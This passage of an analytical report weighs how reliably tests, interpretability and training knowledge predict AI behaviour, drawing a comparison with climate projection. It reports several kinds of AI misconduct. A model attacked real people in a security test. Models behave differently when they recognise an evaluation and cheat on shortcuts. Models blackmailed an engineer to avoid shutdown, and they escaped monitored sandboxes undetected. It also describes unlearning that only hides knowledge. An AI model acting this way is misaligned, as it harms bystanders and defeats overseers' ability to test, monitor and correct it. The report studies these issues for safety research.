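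This is a useful form of extrapolation by sampling. It gives numerical forecasts of a large model's rare failures without any knowledge of how the model works. But it assumes that the queries in testing and deployment come from the same distribution. Hydrologists make a similar assumption when they use this kind of mathematics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records. Their estimate may be good until the climate changes or somebody builds a dam. Likewise, a new method of attack or a new tool connected to the model could make a forecast from earlier queries irrelevant.

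### How readable large models are

For years, most researchers thought individual neurons in large models were too confusing to study directly. The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. The second network is fitted to a sample of the first one's activity, so it may have the same weakness as Friedman's simplified models.

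In 2026 several groups argued that neurons were more readable than this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits traced through neurons were as sparse as those traced through the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

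Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one idea and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". That estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have little else in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Individual facts were spread over many neurons, though most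 of those neurons represented related concepts.

Predicting a network from its neurons requires working out their combined effect as well as reading each one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have more readable parts and still be harder to predict, because more parts act together on each token.

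Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test their descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons will fire. This is a better test than asking whether a description sounds plausible, but predicting a single neuron falls far short of predicting what a whole model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Rare behaviour is especially hard to predict. One neuron they describe responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. A description based on a small sample of text could easily miss that mode, which might matter in a new situation.

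### From explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of the mechanisms in neural networks, which proved difficult to obtain. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

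One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. The team also investigates misbehaviour after it happens, for example by examining what a model was representing internally when it broke into a real computer system.

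A monitor can examine a model's internal activations when a new situation arises, so it does not have to forecast what the model will do. But its developers still have to extrapolate, because they have checked it only on cases they already knew about. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors has become more urgent as models' written reasoning reveals less.

Some of these tools translate activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry information about the activation, but the training does not directly reward true descriptions. The group therefore checked its main findings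 with other methods.

They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although the model never mentioned this in its output. This is a serious problem for extrapolation by sampling, because if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, developers can run many more tests of the same kind without learning how it will behave in use. An internal measurement can reveal that the model represents the situation as a test, but does not by itself show what the model would do if it took the situation to be real.

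Internal evidence can also contradict a reassuring test result. Developers sometimes retrain a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, then check that it can no longer answer questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models retrained to unlearn knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, there is reason to expect that a different prompt or a little further training could bring it back. A developer who looked only at the falling test scores would not have predicted this. Researchers can find hidden knowledge without an account of the whole network, but they would need one to show that no such knowledge remains.

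## How far the climate defence carries over to neural networks

Climate scientists defend their projections with physical understanding, past performance, agreement among models and independent lines of evidence. Each has a rough counterpart for neural networks, but the comparison is mostly this report's reconstruction. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) mentions weather forecasting, but neither it nor the other work discussed below sets out a parallel with climate projections.

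### What exact copies make possible

A developer can copy a trained network exactly, change a single weight, run both versions on the same input and repeat the experiment a million times, which nobody can do with the Earth. This removes much of the extrapolator's circle, because the developer can experiment on a copy of the network to be predicted instead of on a model of it, as when rats stand in for humans.

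A test of an AI system uses the real network but only approximates the situations it will meet, because developers cannot copy its users, the software it connects to and the files that pile up over months of work. In a climate projection, the scenario is exact, because somebody has specified it year by year, but the simulated Earth is an approximation.

Viewed purely as arithmetic, a network meets all four conditions for extrapolating by mechanism. Its weights are the same in use as in testing, unless the developer retrains it. Every neuron follows the same formula whatever the input, whereas a climate model's formula for clouds may fail in a warmer world. The full list of weights omits nothing, and running the network gives the combined effect of all its parts. But this helps only a developer who already has the input, and running the network on that input is a test. Developers need to understand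 the network to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has thought of.

For those, researchers need a description they can reason with, such as "this neuron detects French", and the conditions are then much harder to meet. Physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation before anyone built a climate model. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a network's parts will do after training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results.

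Researchers therefore have to infer what each part does from samples of its activity. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study that searched a collection of text for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT. The sentences showed a clear pattern, but it vanished when the researchers used a different collection.

The parts of a network that researchers understand may also account for little of its behaviour. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. Climate scientists can express the effect of an omitted process in watts, because energy is conserved, but nobody knows of a similar law that would let researchers measure how much an undiscovered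 feature affects a model's honesty.

### A hundred networks that passed the same test

The nearest thing to an ensemble of climate models is a set of networks trained on one task from different random initial weights. Runs of a single climate model from different starting conditions have different weather but the same equations, whereas networks with different initial weights can learn different rules. Changing the training settings can likewise produce a different circuit for modular addition.

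In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. On sentences like those in the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences chosen to make shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66%, when guessing would have given 50%. A developer who had trained only one of the networks and tested it in the usual way could not have known how accurate it would be on these sentences.

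The networks also made many of the same mistakes. All 100 gave the wrong answer to 526 of the 9,815 familiar examples, which would be practically impossible if their errors were independent. Some of those examples probably had wrong labels. But the networks also shared their training data and almost all their starting weights, much as climate models share code and assumptions.

Later work suggests that researchers can sometimes detect such differences from the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study of the same 100 networks, in which researchers checked whether they could gradually change one network's weights into another's without passing through settings that perform badly. The results divided the networks into almost the same two groups as their scores on the difficult sentences did. Researchers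 would still have to test at least one network from each group to learn which group used the shortcut.

Small differences between runs can also come from the choice of test examples rather than from real differences between the trained networks. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), researchers trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller network's test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The researchers estimated that this would have been only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples, so over 90% of the variance came from the particular examples in the test. For the larger network, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance reflected real differences. The gap between 0 and 66% is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples.

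These networks are tiny by today's standards, and the spread may be smaller in current models. Developers seldom test this, because training a leading model many times would cost too much. They can compare models from different companies, but those models learn from much of the same text and may share its faults.

An incident in July 2026 shows how different models can make the same mistake. During a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos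 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas the atmosphere behaves the same whether or not a satellite is measuring it. Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a test, but developers also have to worry about models that correctly recognise a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic had reported about 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview, as cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The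 two figures come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to the trend.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no failures. If the tests resemble ordinary use, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But if the model never considered that it might be in a test in only 40 of the runs (4%), and only those runs resemble ordinary use, the limit rises to about 7%. That limit may be too high, since a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, or too low, since a model can represent a situation as a test without mentioning it.

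The effect of a model recognising that it is being tested depends on what it thinks the test measures. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

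A tentative result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to conflict with this. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line in the instructions described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. But the line disclosed what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a test, so the two results may be compatible.

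A test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is in use. Hausfather's group could correct old climate projections for errors in the forcing, but developers have no independent estimate of how much recognising a test changed a model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

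Researchers can try to separate these explanations by intervening inside the network. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, in which steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. If steering removes the signs that the model recognises an evaluation and the model still behaves well, recognition is less likely to explain its good behaviour. However, steering may also put the network into a state it would never reach in use.

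Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Models can be wrong about whether a situation is simulated. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

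### Training that carried over and training that did not

Developers also know how they trained a network, and might use this to predict its behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied when this works in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI.

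The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each of several kinds of further training. The model faced three kinds of dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
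| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice used much less text and resembled the test much less, yet it worked as well as the best of the other methods and gave the best overall result in a broader automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. After such training, the test score no longer distinguished good models from bad ones, just as agreement with the temperature record doesn't distinguish between climate models tuned to it.

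Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as correct answers. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19%. Following the same idea, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The explanation therefore predicted something new, but it concerns the training and does not identify what changed inside the network.

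They acknowledge that this gap limits their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings. Retraining makes the gap more serious because each round may change a network's mechanism, whereas the physics of carbon dioxide stays the same from one version of a climate model to the next. In their experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training for harmlessness. In separate work on automated alignment research, Anthropic did not test whether improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

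### Whether the evidence can fail separately

Agreement between behavioural tests, internal evidence and knowledge of training is more convincing if each can go wrong in a different way, and to some extent they can. Activations can show that a model recognises a test when its output does not, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Knowledge of training can also give developers reason to distrust a good score, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

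But these lines of evidence share some weaknesses. Researchers usually interpret a network using its activity on inputs they thought to try, so tests and interpretation would both miss a mechanism that becomes active only in an unforeseen situation. Knowledge of training also depends on tests, because Kutasov's group used them to find out which training worked. The models in those experiments could not have learned about the blackmail test from their original training data, which predated its publication, but they might still have recognised the scenario as artificial. A shared mistake of this kind can make three agreeing lines of evidence little stronger than one.

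Developers can also consider what a model is able to do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Mythos Preview, draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and evidence about abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing anything down. A limit on such abilities is perhaps the closest counterpart to a physical limit. If a model cannot carry out some kind of sabotage without writing out a plan, a monitor that reads its reasoning may catch it, even in a situation nobody foresaw.

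But such limits can change with the next model. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found that, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. The institute also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, not counting the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The figure for earlier models was less than 15%. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

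### How far to rely on interpretability

Amodei argued in 2025 that developers need to see inside models because they cannot trust the behaviour of a model that might be deceiving them. Relying on behaviour alone would be a little like asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal a wide range of problems, and expected it within five to ten years. As early evidence, he cited an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

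Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that large networks are complex systems, which scientists seldom understand by tracing every part. Meteorologists, for example, do not track individual molecules. They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp without losing the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. And they consider the field's record poor. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, but the parts they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

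The objection about unusual cases is strong, and the simplified networks that failed on deeply nested brackets support it. The comparison with meteorology is less convincing. Climate scientists do not follow molecules either, yet they can extrapolate by mechanism because the planet's energy budget follows simple laws at a large scale. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly recommend studying patterns across many neurons. That could work, but researchers would have to find patterns that persist in new situations, and so far they have nothing as dependable as the conservation of energy.

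Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once shared the hope that interpretability would make safeguards highly reliable. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that critics of behavioural tests held interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and nobody knows whether understanding even 99% of a model would rule out deception. Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, though this forecast about research could be wrong. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda, described the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead".

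One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argued that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem of proof by running that part alone and discarding the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Others replied that explanations so far covered perhaps 20 to 50% of the small parts of models they addressed, and that thousands of individually sensible rules might still combine in unexpected ways. Another reader, who had experience in neuroscience, doubted that easy access and unlimited experiments would solve that field's basic problems. If so, being able to copy a network is less of an advantage over climate science than it seems.

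Nanda still wants interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. This argument from independent lines of evidence seems more realistic than either relying on interpretability or largely abandoning it. In 2025, Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning was probably a better first choice, since a model working at the limit of its abilities would likely need to write down intermediate steps. AISI's results suggest that models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning, which makes evidence from a model's internals more valuable than it was then.
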